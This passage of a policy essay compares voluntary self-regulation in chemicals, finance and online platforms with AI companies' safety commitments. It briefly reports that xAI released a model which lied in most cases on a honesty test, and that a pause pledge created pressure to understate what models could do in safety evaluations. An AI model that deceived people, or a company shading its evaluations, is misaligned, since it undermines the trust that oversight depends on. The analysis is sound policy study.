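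Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents than against pollution, probably because an accident damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. If self-interest explains the difference between accidents and pollution, AI companies are more likely to keep promises to protect their model weights from theft than promises to pause development for everyone else's safety.

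Dirtier companies were overrepresented among the members from the beginning, and a promise without measurable targets gave them no reason to change. King and Lenox checked whether dirty companies rushed to join or clean ones left in the following years and found no evidence of either, so this history does not quite show companies copying a rule-breaker.

### What outside certification added

The obvious remedy was outside inspection. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted Lenox as "skeptical of the prospects of industry self-regulation", partly because Responsible Care had no means of enforcement. The industry was by then moving towards outside checks, and from 2005 the programme required its members to get third-party certification.

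Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on their emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data on 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

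The design of the codes may explain the disappointment. If a code requires a company to have a waste-reduction plan, an inspector can confirm that the plan exists even if the company goes on polluting as before. Gallagher similarly argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that audits won't solve the problem in AI if the standards behind them are hollow.

Inspection achieved more in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the industry institute set up after Three Mile Island highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice showed its own assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute could therefore rely on a regulator with the power to punish. It also oversaw a few companies that government regulation partly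 shielded from competition, so a careful operator was less likely to lose business to a careless one. AI companies are also few, but they compete fiercely, and no US federal regulator has comparable powers over them.

### Copying among AI companies

AI companies imitate one another's safety policies. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's first policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. Companies might therefore also imitate a rival that abandons a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models, and Gallagher predicted that the rest of the industry would follow.

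However, Gallagher's examples are weak evidence for copying. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said that the older model's evaluations covered the update, and later said that it had also run additional ones.

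xAI's release came six months before Anthropic's change, and Google's came in the same month, so it is hard to see either as an imitation of Anthropic. It is more likely that the same commercial pressure acted on all of them. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors in enormously expensive training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. A company under that pressure needs no bad example to follow.

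When one company drops a pledge, the next may still find it easier to do the same, because it can point to the first. And if a company's pledge to pause depends on what its competitors do, a rival's conduct can release the company from the pledge without a breach.

### Whether AI companies' promises still mean anything

Anthropic's change started an argument about whether anyone should believe such promises again. Zvi, a commentator on AI, reports that some observers consider AI companies' safety commitments not "worth the paper that they were never printed on". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, had called the policy empty from the beginning and asked people to stop being surprised each time such a promise fails. Ruben Bloom recalled hearing from Anthropic employees in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When that assurance lapsed,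 the scaling policy became the new reason to trust Anthropic, until the company dropped the policy's central promise as well.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so its defenders can say it kept to the text. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics Zvi quotes, answered that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. When someone complained online that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force a pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on whether they would, and by April 2026 the probability on it was about zero.

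The main reply is that dropping an unworkable promise openly is better than breaking it quietly. Zvi, though very critical of Anthropic, accepts this: "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." Habryka likewise thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, though he also thought it should never have published the policy and should still answer for breaking its word.

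Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, also said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher, because a dangerous result could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. But if the pressure was real, the promise to pause was making the company's safety tests less trustworthy, and outsiders may learn more from those tests without the promise. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, added that the new commitments offer more checkable information about risks, with third parties involved. Habryka replied that if a company keeps experimenting with different firm commitments, they aren't firm.

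A promise is informative if hearing it should change what an outsider expects the company to do, and by that standard "worthless" is too strong. Zvi notes that Anthropic did put in place the precautions its policy required for its third danger level, so the policy predicted its conduct when the burden was bearable. The promise that failed was to accept a potentially enormous loss at some future date, and outsiders should now heavily discount promises of that kind from any company. They have less reason to discount a promise to publish a report by a certain day, which is easy to keep and which anyone can check. Zvi similarly places more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its saying it will take one later.

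Openness also preserves some of a promise's value. If companies reliably announce when they drop a commitment, outsiders can rely on the remaining ones until they hear otherwise. After a secret breach, they would have to doubt every commitment. But an announcement helps only if it comes early enough for others to respond, and it does not undo what the promise has already achieved. Habryka argues that Anthropic's employees benefited hugely from the old policy because it made working there socially acceptable and quietened their critics.

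People who agree that the promise failed can still disagree about what to do next. Gallagher wants independent experts to write the safety standards under government oversight, as a private board writes American accounting standards under the securities regulator's supervision. Zvi's account of the reaction is closer to cynicism. In it, he asks why any other company should commit itself if Anthropic can't, and adds that "this government is not going to help".

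## Finance: small failures that brought no law until the 2008 crash

The US government has left a failing voluntary arrangement in place before, even after its own officials had described the risk. In the 1990s the risk came from derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of corn. Companies use them to protect themselves against price changes, and traders use them to bet on those changes with little money of their own. Banks and securities firms increasingly arranged these contracts privately ("over the counter") instead of trading them on exchanges, and the private deals were largely unregulated until after the 2008 crash.

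### The losses of 1994 and the six firms' offer

In May 1994 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, warned that derivatives posed risks to the whole financial system and that their regulation had gaps. Large losses soon followed. According to GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996), Orange County in California filed for bankruptcy that December after losing an estimated $1.7 billion on its treasurer's investments. Two months later Barings, a 200-year-old British bank, failed because one employee had lost more than $1 billion. The employee both made and recorded trades, which made it possible to hide the losses. The bank's internal auditors had reported this weakness, but its managers did nothing.

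Members of Congress introduced six bills on derivatives in 1994, three of them before GAO's warning. Their proposals included making dealers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and stopping banks from speculating with derivatives. None of the six passed, and four later bills were still in committee in July 1996.

The largest gap concerned securities firms. Bank regulators could examine everything a bank did, but the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees the futures exchanges, had power only over firms registered with them. Securities firms did their private derivatives deals through unregistered affiliates. One of the 1994 bills, described in GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994), would have made regulators set consistent standards for capital, accounting and examinations, but GAO pointed out that even this bill left out the affiliates.

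On 9 March 1995, six investment banks offered to police their own derivatives business. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Salomon Brothers, Lehman Brothers and CS First Boston called themselves the Derivatives Policy Group and promised to follow agreed guidance on controlling risk. All but CS First Boston, whose affiliate the Bank of England already regulated, also promised to send quarterly figures to the SEC and the CFTC and have outside auditors check their compliance. The Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) reported that the firms hoped to prevent a crackdown by Congress.

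The SEC had brought the group together and helped draft its rules. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, said he had resisted seeking a law partly because "I would not know precisely what to ask for". Congress had plenty of proposals by then, but had found it hard to act because the federal regulators disagreed about who should oversee the market.

The six firms' offer came too late to have stopped the 1994 bills. Republicans had also just taken control of Congress, so later bills might have failed anyway. But the offer probably helped prevent legislation to some extent, because it gave the SEC a reason to tell Congress that no law was necessary. It covered every large securities firm that dealt in derivatives, but not the three insurance companies whose affiliates did. GAO called it a positive step but noted that neither agency could examine the affiliates, order them to change anything or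 make them hold more capital.

The losses had more effect where regulators already had authority. Bank regulators demanded more information about derivatives and improved their examinations. In September 1996 they issued rules requiring banks to hold capital against market losses, though a 1991 law and international negotiations had already been pushing them to do so.

### A rescue without public money

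Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for rich people and institutions. Its partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. It mostly bet that unusually wide gaps between the prices of similar investments would narrow. Even these gaps were still small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make the bets profitable. In August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Frightened investors around the world moved to the safest assets, and the gaps widened.

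LTCM lost $1.8 billion that August. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) reports that at the end of the month it had over $125 billion in assets but $2.3 billion in capital. A further fall of less than 2% in the assets' value would have wiped out that capital.

The Derivatives Policy Group's reports listed each firm's 20 largest exposures after subtracting collateral, the assets a borrower hands over as security. SEC officials told GAO that LTCM had not shown up as a significant exposure for this reason (*Long-Term Capital Management*, 1999). If LTCM owed a firm $500 million and had handed over bonds worth $500 million, the firm's exposure counted as zero. Subtracting collateral is reasonable for a single loan, but if LTCM had defaulted, dozens of lenders would have tried to sell similar bonds at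 once, and their collateral would have been worth much less.

Mandatory reports had not helped either. LTCM's annual statement to the CFTC showed assets about 28 times its capital and derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion. CFTC staff reviewed it along with more than 1,000 others and found no compliance problems, because the agency had no authority over how much risk such a fund took.

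Federal Reserve officials feared that a sudden collapse of LTCM would make some markets stop functioning, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited the fund's main creditors to talks and encouraged them to find a solution. On 23 September, fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The rescue used no public money, and LTCM's partners and investors lost most of their stake.

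Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, had started asking in May whether private derivatives needed more regulation. On 1 October she told Congress that LTCM should serve as a "wakeup call" about unknown risks, in testimony published by the CFTC (1998). POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes how Congress instead used a spending bill that month to bar her agency from acting on derivatives for six months, so that a group of senior officials could study the matter.

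That group, which included Born, Levitt and the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, reported in April 1999. It recommended more public reporting by hedge funds, better risk management by their lenders, and new powers for the SEC and the CFTC to collect and check information about affiliates. The report also listed stronger measures, including direct regulation of hedge funds and derivatives dealers, but the group was "not recommending any of them at this time". Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, declined to endorse even the new powers to collect information.

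Meanwhile, twelve large banks and securities firms had formed another group to improve how they managed risk. They proposed to give regulators better reports than the Derivatives Policy Group had, naming each customer and covering more kinds of deal. But the reports would again be voluntary, and GAO objected that firms could withhold information and regulators could not verify what they received. GAO suggested that Congress consider letting the SEC and the CFTC regulate the affiliates. At four major securities firms, the share of assets held outside the registered businesses had grown from 22% in 1994 to 41% in 1998.

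### Why the rescue weakened the case for a law

The creditors' success in containing the damage probably made a law harder to pass. They had failed badly at limiting LTCM's borrowing, but they dealt with the consequences at their own expense, so a legislator who wanted regulation could not point to ruined savers or a bill for taxpayers. The creditors also tightened their lending afterwards, which made it easier to believe that the industry had learned its lesson. LTCM therefore looked like a "resilient" near miss, one that the system had withstood.

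This reading was mistaken, because creditors who can pay for a rescue may still be unable to prevent the next failure. The rescue also depended on the creditors being financially healthy. GAO reports that a default by LTCM might have cost its top 17 counterparties $3 billion to $5 billion, a loss that would not have threatened its major creditors' solvency. A private rescue would be much harder if the likely rescuers were in trouble themselves, as several of these firms were in 2008.

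Besides the rescue, regulation faced official opposition. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had publicly opposed Born's inquiry months before LTCM got into trouble, because they feared it would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. They might have changed their minds if LTCM had collapsed and taken markets down with it, but a smaller loss might not have been enough.

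Their concern about legality was genuine. Under existing law, derivatives that resembled futures had to trade on a regulated exchange, so a court might have ruled that private contracts worth trillions of dollars were unenforceable. In November 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets called this a "cloud of legal uncertainty" that could drive business abroad. It advised that rich investors and institutions trading these contracts did not need new government oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urges Against Derivatives Regulation* reported that this advice came from a year of study that began with LTCM's losses.

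Congress largely followed it in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. The act made the private contracts enforceable by excluding most of them from the CFTC's authority, as long as small investors did not take part. American Banker's *Legislative Update* reports that the House passed a version overwhelmingly on 19 October, but that it stalled in the Senate over worries that it did too little to protect banks' contracts from the CFTC. President Clinton signed the final version on 21 December as part of a spending bill.

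LTCM's near-collapse did not cause this act. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling 2003) explains that Congress had to renew the CFTC's authority in 2000 anyway, and that the exchanges had long complained that their unregulated competitors had an advantage. But the failure did not stop Congress from writing the gap into law two years later. Congress could have made the contracts enforceable and still required dealers to report them and hold capital against them.

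### Supervision by consent

European law did more than LTCM to bring American investment banks under supervision. A directive required foreign financial groups operating in the European Union to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group, or face significant restrictions. In 2004 the SEC responded with its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. An investment bank that joined agreed to let the SEC supervise its parent company and unregulated affiliates. In return, it could use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital its brokerage business needed, which was generally to its advantage.

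This arrangement was much stronger than the Derivatives Policy Group. The SEC could inspect the firms, and they had to meet standards for capital and liquidity (cash and assets they could quickly turn into cash), although they could leave the arrangement. Five investment banks without another main regulator joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, and JP Morgan bought it with financing from the Federal Reserve. Six months later, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. Those requirements were inadequate. The liquidity standard allowed for a firm in trouble losing its unsecured loans for a year, but not for lenders also refusing to lend against good collateral, as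 they did to Bear Stearns in the crisis.

The SEC's staff knew beforehand that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers had too few staff and sometimes too little expertise in mortgages. They did not try to make it reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, to the program before completing their inspections. The inspector general did not claim that better oversight would have saved the bank.

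The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme the day after the inspector general reported. In his *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's authority, and that the report's main findings stemmed from the fact that no law made any agency the regulator of these firms.

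Cox was right that a supervisor has less influence over a firm that can leave. But his explanation was also convenient for the SEC, because its staff did not need a new law to finish an inspection before admitting a firm, or to press a bank about risks they had already noticed. If membership had been compulsory under the same standards, Bear Stearns would still have met them. By the time the program closed, it also had little left to supervise. Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

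### What Dodd-Frank put in place

Congress finally replaced these arrangements in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which passed the Senate after the hearing on Goldman Sachs's emails.

| Area | Before the crash | Under Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Private derivatives | Voluntary reports from a few securities firms; most contracts outside the CFTC's authority after 2000 | Dealers must register, report their trades, hold capital and collect collateral. Many standard contracts must go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and covers defaults |
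| Hedge funds | Lenders were supposed to limit borrowing | Managers of larger funds must register with the SEC and report on their borrowing and risks |
| Parent companies of investment banks | SEC supervision for firms that opted in | Federal Reserve supervision of large bank holding companies, and of other financial firms that a council of regulators considers dangerous to the system |

The act also stopped large bank holding companies that had taken federal rescue money from escaping Federal Reserve supervision simply by giving up their banks. This mattered for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had become bank holding companies only during the crisis.

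These rules covered more firms than the voluntary schemes did, and regulators could enforce them. Several resembled what GAO or the 1994 bills had proposed, so a lack of ideas did not cause the long delay. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, largely because of derivatives sold by an affiliate. GAO had warned about insurers' derivatives affiliates in both 1994 and 1996. The earlier failures had helped officials identify the gap, but it took the 2008 crash to get Congress to close it.

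### LIBOR before and after the proof

A British case moved much faster once investigators had proof. LIBOR was an interest rate meant to show what large banks in London paid to borrow from one another. Derivatives, mortgages and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. The British Bankers' Association, a trade group, ran it. Every day a panel of banks submitted estimates of their own borrowing costs, and the association's agent dropped the highest and lowest quarters and averaged the rest.

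The banks did not have to show that they had borrowed at those rates. A bank could submit a low figure to look healthy, or a figure that suited its traders' positions. In spring 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported suspicions that banks were understating their rates. That June, Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sent the Bank of England suggestions for making LIBOR more credible. The bankers' association consulted the market, strengthened its oversight somewhat and went on running the benchmark.

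On 27 June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million. The authorities published messages in which the bank's traders asked colleagues to submit rates that would benefit them. Its chairman and chief executive announced their resignations within a week. The government then asked Martin Wheatley, a senior financial regulator, to review LIBOR. The Wheatley Review, published on 28 September, recommended regulating the banks' submissions, taking the benchmark away from the British Bankers' Association and making deliberate manipulation a crime. Parliament put the necessary powers and the new offence into the Financial Services Act 2012, which became law that December. From April 2013, people who manipulated LIBOR faced up to seven years in prison.

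The messages and the fines mattered. In 2008 a bank could say its estimates were honest, but after the Barclays settlement nobody could treat the problem as only a suspicion. American investigators had spent years gathering the evidence, using legal powers that no regulator had over the derivatives affiliates in 1995.

Yet no derivatives law followed when the SEC and the CFTC fined Bankers Trust, a leading derivatives dealer, $10 million in December 1994, after recorded phone calls showed its staff understating a client's losses. The authorities could punish that deception under existing law, and the case did not point to a particular rule that Congress needed to change. The Barclays case exposed a specific gap, because submitting a rate to LIBOR was not a regulated activity. Parliament could make it one without redesigning the financial system.

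The government could also add the LIBOR provisions to the Financial Services Bill, which it had introduced in January 2012 to reorganise the country's financial regulators. If Barclays had settled a year later, Parliament would have needed another bill, and the reform might have taken much longer. The bankers' association did not resist losing control of the benchmark, whereas derivatives dealers had fought regulation throughout the 1990s. The public was also much angrier at banks after the crash than in 1994, so the scandal alone can't explain the speed of the reform.

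The new law was better than the association's oversight because it covered every bank that submitted rates and gave a regulator power to punish them. But banks now did little of the borrowing that LIBOR was supposed to measure, and the law could not fix that basic weakness. Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with rates based on actual transactions, and the last panel of banks stopped submitting dollar rates in June 2023. The new offence did not cover earlier conduct, so prosecutors charged traders with the older offence of conspiracy to defraud. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the best-known conviction, Tom Hayes's, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about whether Hayes's submissions were honest.

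## Online platforms: voluntary codes that became law and codes that did not

The German government needed only a few hundred posts and some ordinary user accounts to show that social networks were not keeping their promises. Parliament passed a law less than four months after the results came out. British investigators, by contrast, had needed years of work and strong legal powers to prove that banks had manipulated LIBOR. American regulators ran checks similar to Germany's on websites' privacy practices in 1998 and 2000, but Congress passed only a law on children's privacy.

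### Germany's 24-hour promise

In September 2015, after a wave of xenophobic posts, the German justice minister, Heiko Maas, agreed with Facebook to set up a task force on hate speech. Google (for YouTube), Twitter and several civil society groups joined it. That December, the Task Force against illegal online hate speech published *Together against Hate Speech* (2015), which lists what the companies would aim to do by the middle of 2016. Most importantly, they would review most reported posts within 24 hours and remove them "if necessary". They would judge posts by their own rules and by German law, under which inciting hatred, denying the Holocaust and displaying Nazi symbols are crimes.

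This commitment was weaker than a promise to delete all illegal hate speech within a day, because a company could review a post on time, wrongly decide that it was legal, and still say it had met the commitment.

The justice and family ministries paid jugendschutz.net, a youth protection organisation that had sat on the task force, to test the companies. The results are in *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2016) and a second report with the same title (2017). The second test, in January and February 2017, worked as follows:

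1. Staff searched by hand for criminal posts, using phrases such as "Heil Hitler" and looking through the contacts of people who posted such things. They collected 180 posts on each network.
2. They reported the posts from ordinary accounts with no visible link to jugendschutz.net, and checked after 24 hours, 48 hours and a week whether the posts were still there.
3. They reported the remaining posts again from accredited accounts, which only YouTube and Twitter offered.
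4. After another week, they emailed whatever was left directly to the companies.

The first test, in summer 2016, used 622 posts and followed much the same steps. The table counts a post as removed if the company deleted it or blocked it in Germany.

| Network | Removed after an ordinary user's report, 2016 | Removed after an ordinary user's report, 2017 | Removed by the end of the 2017 test |
|---|---|---|---|
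| YouTube | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Facebook | 46% | 39% | 93% |
| Twitter | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Twitter ignored almost every report from ordinary users but later removed the same posts when a recognised organisation complained, so it could hardly argue that it had considered them legal.

The figures don't measure how much hate speech the networks carried, because jugendschutz.net chose the posts. Facebook's fall from 46% to 39% could also be chance, given the size of the samples. But Facebook removed only 33% of the posts within 24 hours and Twitter removed none, although both had promised to deal with the majority in that time. jugendschutz.net concluded that only YouTube was keeping the promise.

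### A minister who had promised a law

Maas announced the first results in September 2016 and said he would decide what to do after the next test, in March. Reuters' *German minister sets March deadline for fight against online hate* (2016) quoted Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of parliament, who complained that the deadline put off any real action for another six months. It also quoted Věra Jourová, the EU's justice commissioner, who was counting on voluntary steps and preferred to avoid deadlines.

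Maas became more explicit over the autumn. In October he called the prospect of legal liability a "sword of Damocles" hanging over the companies, according to Out-Law News (2016). In November he said that if the removal rate stayed so low, "then we'll take legislative measures", as Associated Press' *Germany* (2016) reported. Accepting another promise after this would have embarrassed him. The companies also knew roughly what would happen if they failed. The threat model suggests that companies have most reason to comply in this situation.

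On 14 March 2017 Maas published both the second test and a draft law. He credited the companies with initial improvements but said that "too few comments are deleted", and not quickly enough, according to DW's *Germany to force Facebook, Twitter to delete hate speech* (2017). The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Draft Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) describes the promise, quotes the rates of 90%, 39% and 1%, and likewise concludes that voluntary measures were inadequate.

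Officials must have started drafting before the second test was published, so the results alone did not produce the bill. There were other motives too. The draft mentions fake news in the 2016 US election campaign, and Fortune (2017) reported that many German politicians feared something similar in their own election that year. Recorded hate crimes had risen by 77% in 2015, according to DW's *Maas threatens sanctions over hate speech posts* (2016). Germany might have passed some law on social networks even without the task force. However, the promise clearly influenced what the law required, since the bill used the same 24-hour limit. If all three companies had done as well as YouTube, Maas would have lost his main argument.

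YouTube raised its removal rate from 10% to 90% in half a year, but the law still covered every large network, including YouTube, the only one that had complied. When a government threatens to regulate a whole industry, a company's restraint can help it avoid the law only if its rivals restrain themselves too.

### Whether the law led to too much deletion

The Bundestag, the German parliament, passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) on 30 June 2017. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2017) explains that it applied to networks with at least two million registered users in the country. They had to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal posts usually within seven days. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to report twice a year on how they handled them. Fines could reach €50 million. The law covered posts that were already illegal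 under 22 provisions of the criminal code and did not make any new kind of speech illegal.

This rule was stronger than the promise because it covered all the large networks, dropped the qualification about "the majority" of posts, and gave an authority the power to punish. Whether it was better depends mostly on how many legal posts it caused companies to delete.

Critics argued that companies would delete posts whenever they were unsure, because they might be fined for leaving up an illegal post but would lose almost nothing by deleting a legal one. Human Rights Watch (2018) said the law turned companies into "overzealous censors" and gave users no right to appeal to a court. David Kaye, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, had told the German government that making companies liable without judicial oversight was incompatible with human rights law, according to ITI Germany's *Germany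 receives letter from UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression* (2017). Petra Sitte of the Left Party complained in parliament that the government had rushed the bill through in a few months.

The government answered that the draft did not endanger freedom of opinion. As a safeguard, the law required the authorities to get a court ruling that a particular post was illegal before they could fine a company for leaving it up.

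Within weeks of NetzDG taking full effect in January 2018, the networks blocked posts or suspended accounts belonging to a politician from the far-right Alternative for Germany, a satirical magazine and a street artist. Human Rights Watch noted that some of these decisions were based on the companies' own rules, not the law.

The first official reports, from the summer of 2018, show that companies rejected most complaints. YouTube removed about 27% of the reported items, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. The Counter Extremism Project's *New Report on Germany’s NetzDG Online Hate Speech Law* said that there was "no threat of over-blocking". This claim comes from an organisation that campaigns for the removal of extremist material, and it is too strong because nobody had checked how many of the removed posts were legal.

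Tworek and Leerssen (2019) note in *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* that the companies first checked each reported post against their own community rules, and considered German law only if the post passed. Most of YouTube's removals were therefore made under its own rules, and the same was probably true of the other two companies. Tworek and Leerssen suggest that the law's most important effect may have been to make companies enforce those rules faster and more consistently. If so, the companies had always said they would remove some of the speech that was lost.

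Facebook also reduced its exposure by putting the NetzDG complaint form on a separate page that took several clicks to reach. It received less than a hundredth as many complaints as YouTube or Twitter. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined it €2 million for under-reporting complaints. Such fines were much rarer than the justice ministry had expected when it drafted the law. The ministry had estimated that there would be about 500 penalty proceedings a year over the handling of complaints.

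Tworek and Leerssen cite a March 2018 poll in which 87% of German voters approved of the law. Its critics were more worried by its appeal to other governments. Human Rights Watch found that Russia, Singapore and the Philippines had each cited it as a good example while considering their own laws on online content.

In 2021 the Bundestag gave users a procedure for contesting a company's decision, which dealt with part of the criticism. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024. The Bavarian government's *Kampf gegen Hass und Hetze* (2024) called NetzDG effective and expressed concern that the EU law would leave gaps.

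### The EU's code on disinformation

The European Commission had taken Jourová's approach to hate speech in May 2016, when it agreed a voluntary code with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube that was also based on reviewing most reports within 24 hours. The Commission's tests showed the companies removing 59% of reported content in May 2017 and about 70% by the end of that year, and DW reported that self-regulation seemed to be working. But Germany passed NetzDG between those two tests, so the threat of fines in one large country may explain part of the improvement.

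Disinformation was harder to address because most false statements are legal. In April 2018 the Commission asked platforms to write a code and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation that October. Its 15 commitments covered advertising on sites that spread falsehoods, political adverts, fake accounts, tools for users and access to data for researchers. Signatories could choose the commitments relevant to their services.

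A panel of media organisations, consumer groups, fact-checkers and academics had reviewed the code before the companies signed it. The panel complained that the code had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement, and called it "by no means self-regulation". Two years later the Commission largely agreed. Its staff assessment of September 2020 found that the code had made platforms' policies more visible, but that companies applied it unevenly across countries. It also found that the code lacked common definitions and left important gaps, and that a voluntary scheme had inherent limits. The Commission could not properly measure the code's effects because the companies decided which data to supply.

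The Commission responded to the weak first code with a longer one backed by law. It proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and published guidance on improving the code in May 2021. The new code of June 2022 had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, with indicators for reporting on them. The first code's failure gave the Commission a reason to connect the code to the Act, but it did not cause the Act, which Ursula von der Leyen had promised in July 2019 as a candidate for Commission president.

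Twitter left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied, "You can run but you can't hide." From that August, the Digital Services Act required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, whether or not they had signed the code, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, now called X, €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate public archive of adverts, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The fine was not for spreading disinformation, but the last two failings were in areas Twitter had promised to improve in 2018, so the law was now enforcing something close to parts of that promise.

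The code became an official code of conduct under the Digital Services Act on 1 July 2025. Signing is still voluntary. For very large platforms that sign, independent auditors check every year whether they keep their commitments, and the Commission uses the code as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has dealt with disinformation.

This gave companies a reason to promise less before the change took effect. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Codification thus strengthened the promises that remained, but companies made fewer of them. Governments that plan to turn AI companies' safety frameworks into legal duties should expect companies to cut their commitments first, unless the law sets a minimum that companies cannot change.

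### American websites and the law that the FTC stopped requesting

In the 1990s the US government left online privacy mostly to the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, checked the results by reviewing what websites told visitors. Its June 1998 report to Congress covered more than 1,400 sites. At least 85% collected personal information, but only 14% of the commercial sites in its random sample said anything about what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy.

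The FTC's survey found that 89% of children's sites collected personal information from children, while few made any serious attempt to involve parents. The FTC asked for a law to protect children straight away, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998. For adults, the FTC gave the industry more time. Its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress in July 1998 that new legal authority would be necessary unless companies showed by the end of the year that they were regulating themselves effectively.

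The deadline passed without a law. A year after the first survey, a university study found that about two thirds of sites now posted some statement about privacy, and the FTC told Congress that legislation was not yet appropriate. It then ran another survey in February 2000. This one covered a random sample of 335 fairly busy sites and 91 of the 100 busiest, and it tested four principles:

- **Notice.** The site says what it collects and why.
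- **Choice.** Visitors can refuse some uses of their data.
- **Access.** They can see the data and correct it.
- **Security.** The site protects the data.

In the random sample, 88% of sites now posted at least one statement about privacy, but only 20% followed all four principles at least partly, compared with 42% of the busiest sites. The industry's main enforcement method was a seal that approved sites could display, and only 8% of the random sample had one. In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a general law on online privacy.

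The FTC withdrew the request after a change of government. Timothy Muris, whom President George W. Bush had chosen as chairman, announced in October 2001 that the agency would put more staff and money into enforcing existing laws and would not seek new ones for the time being. Muris had a serious argument. A 1999 law had just forced banks to send their customers masses of privacy notices that few people could understand, and a badly designed law on websites might have had the same result. But this was an argument about how to write a law, and it did not refute the survey's finding that most sites did not follow the basic principles.

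The FTC's first measure, the share of websites that posted a statement about privacy, had also made the industry look better than it was. A website can quickly post a statement without changing how it handles data, so the share rose fast, from 14% to 88%, and opponents of a law could point to the rise. (The size of the increase is inexact because the samples were drawn differently.) jugendschutz.net avoided this problem by measuring whether posts were removed. Scores that reward AI companies for publishing a document have the same weakness as the FTC's first measure.

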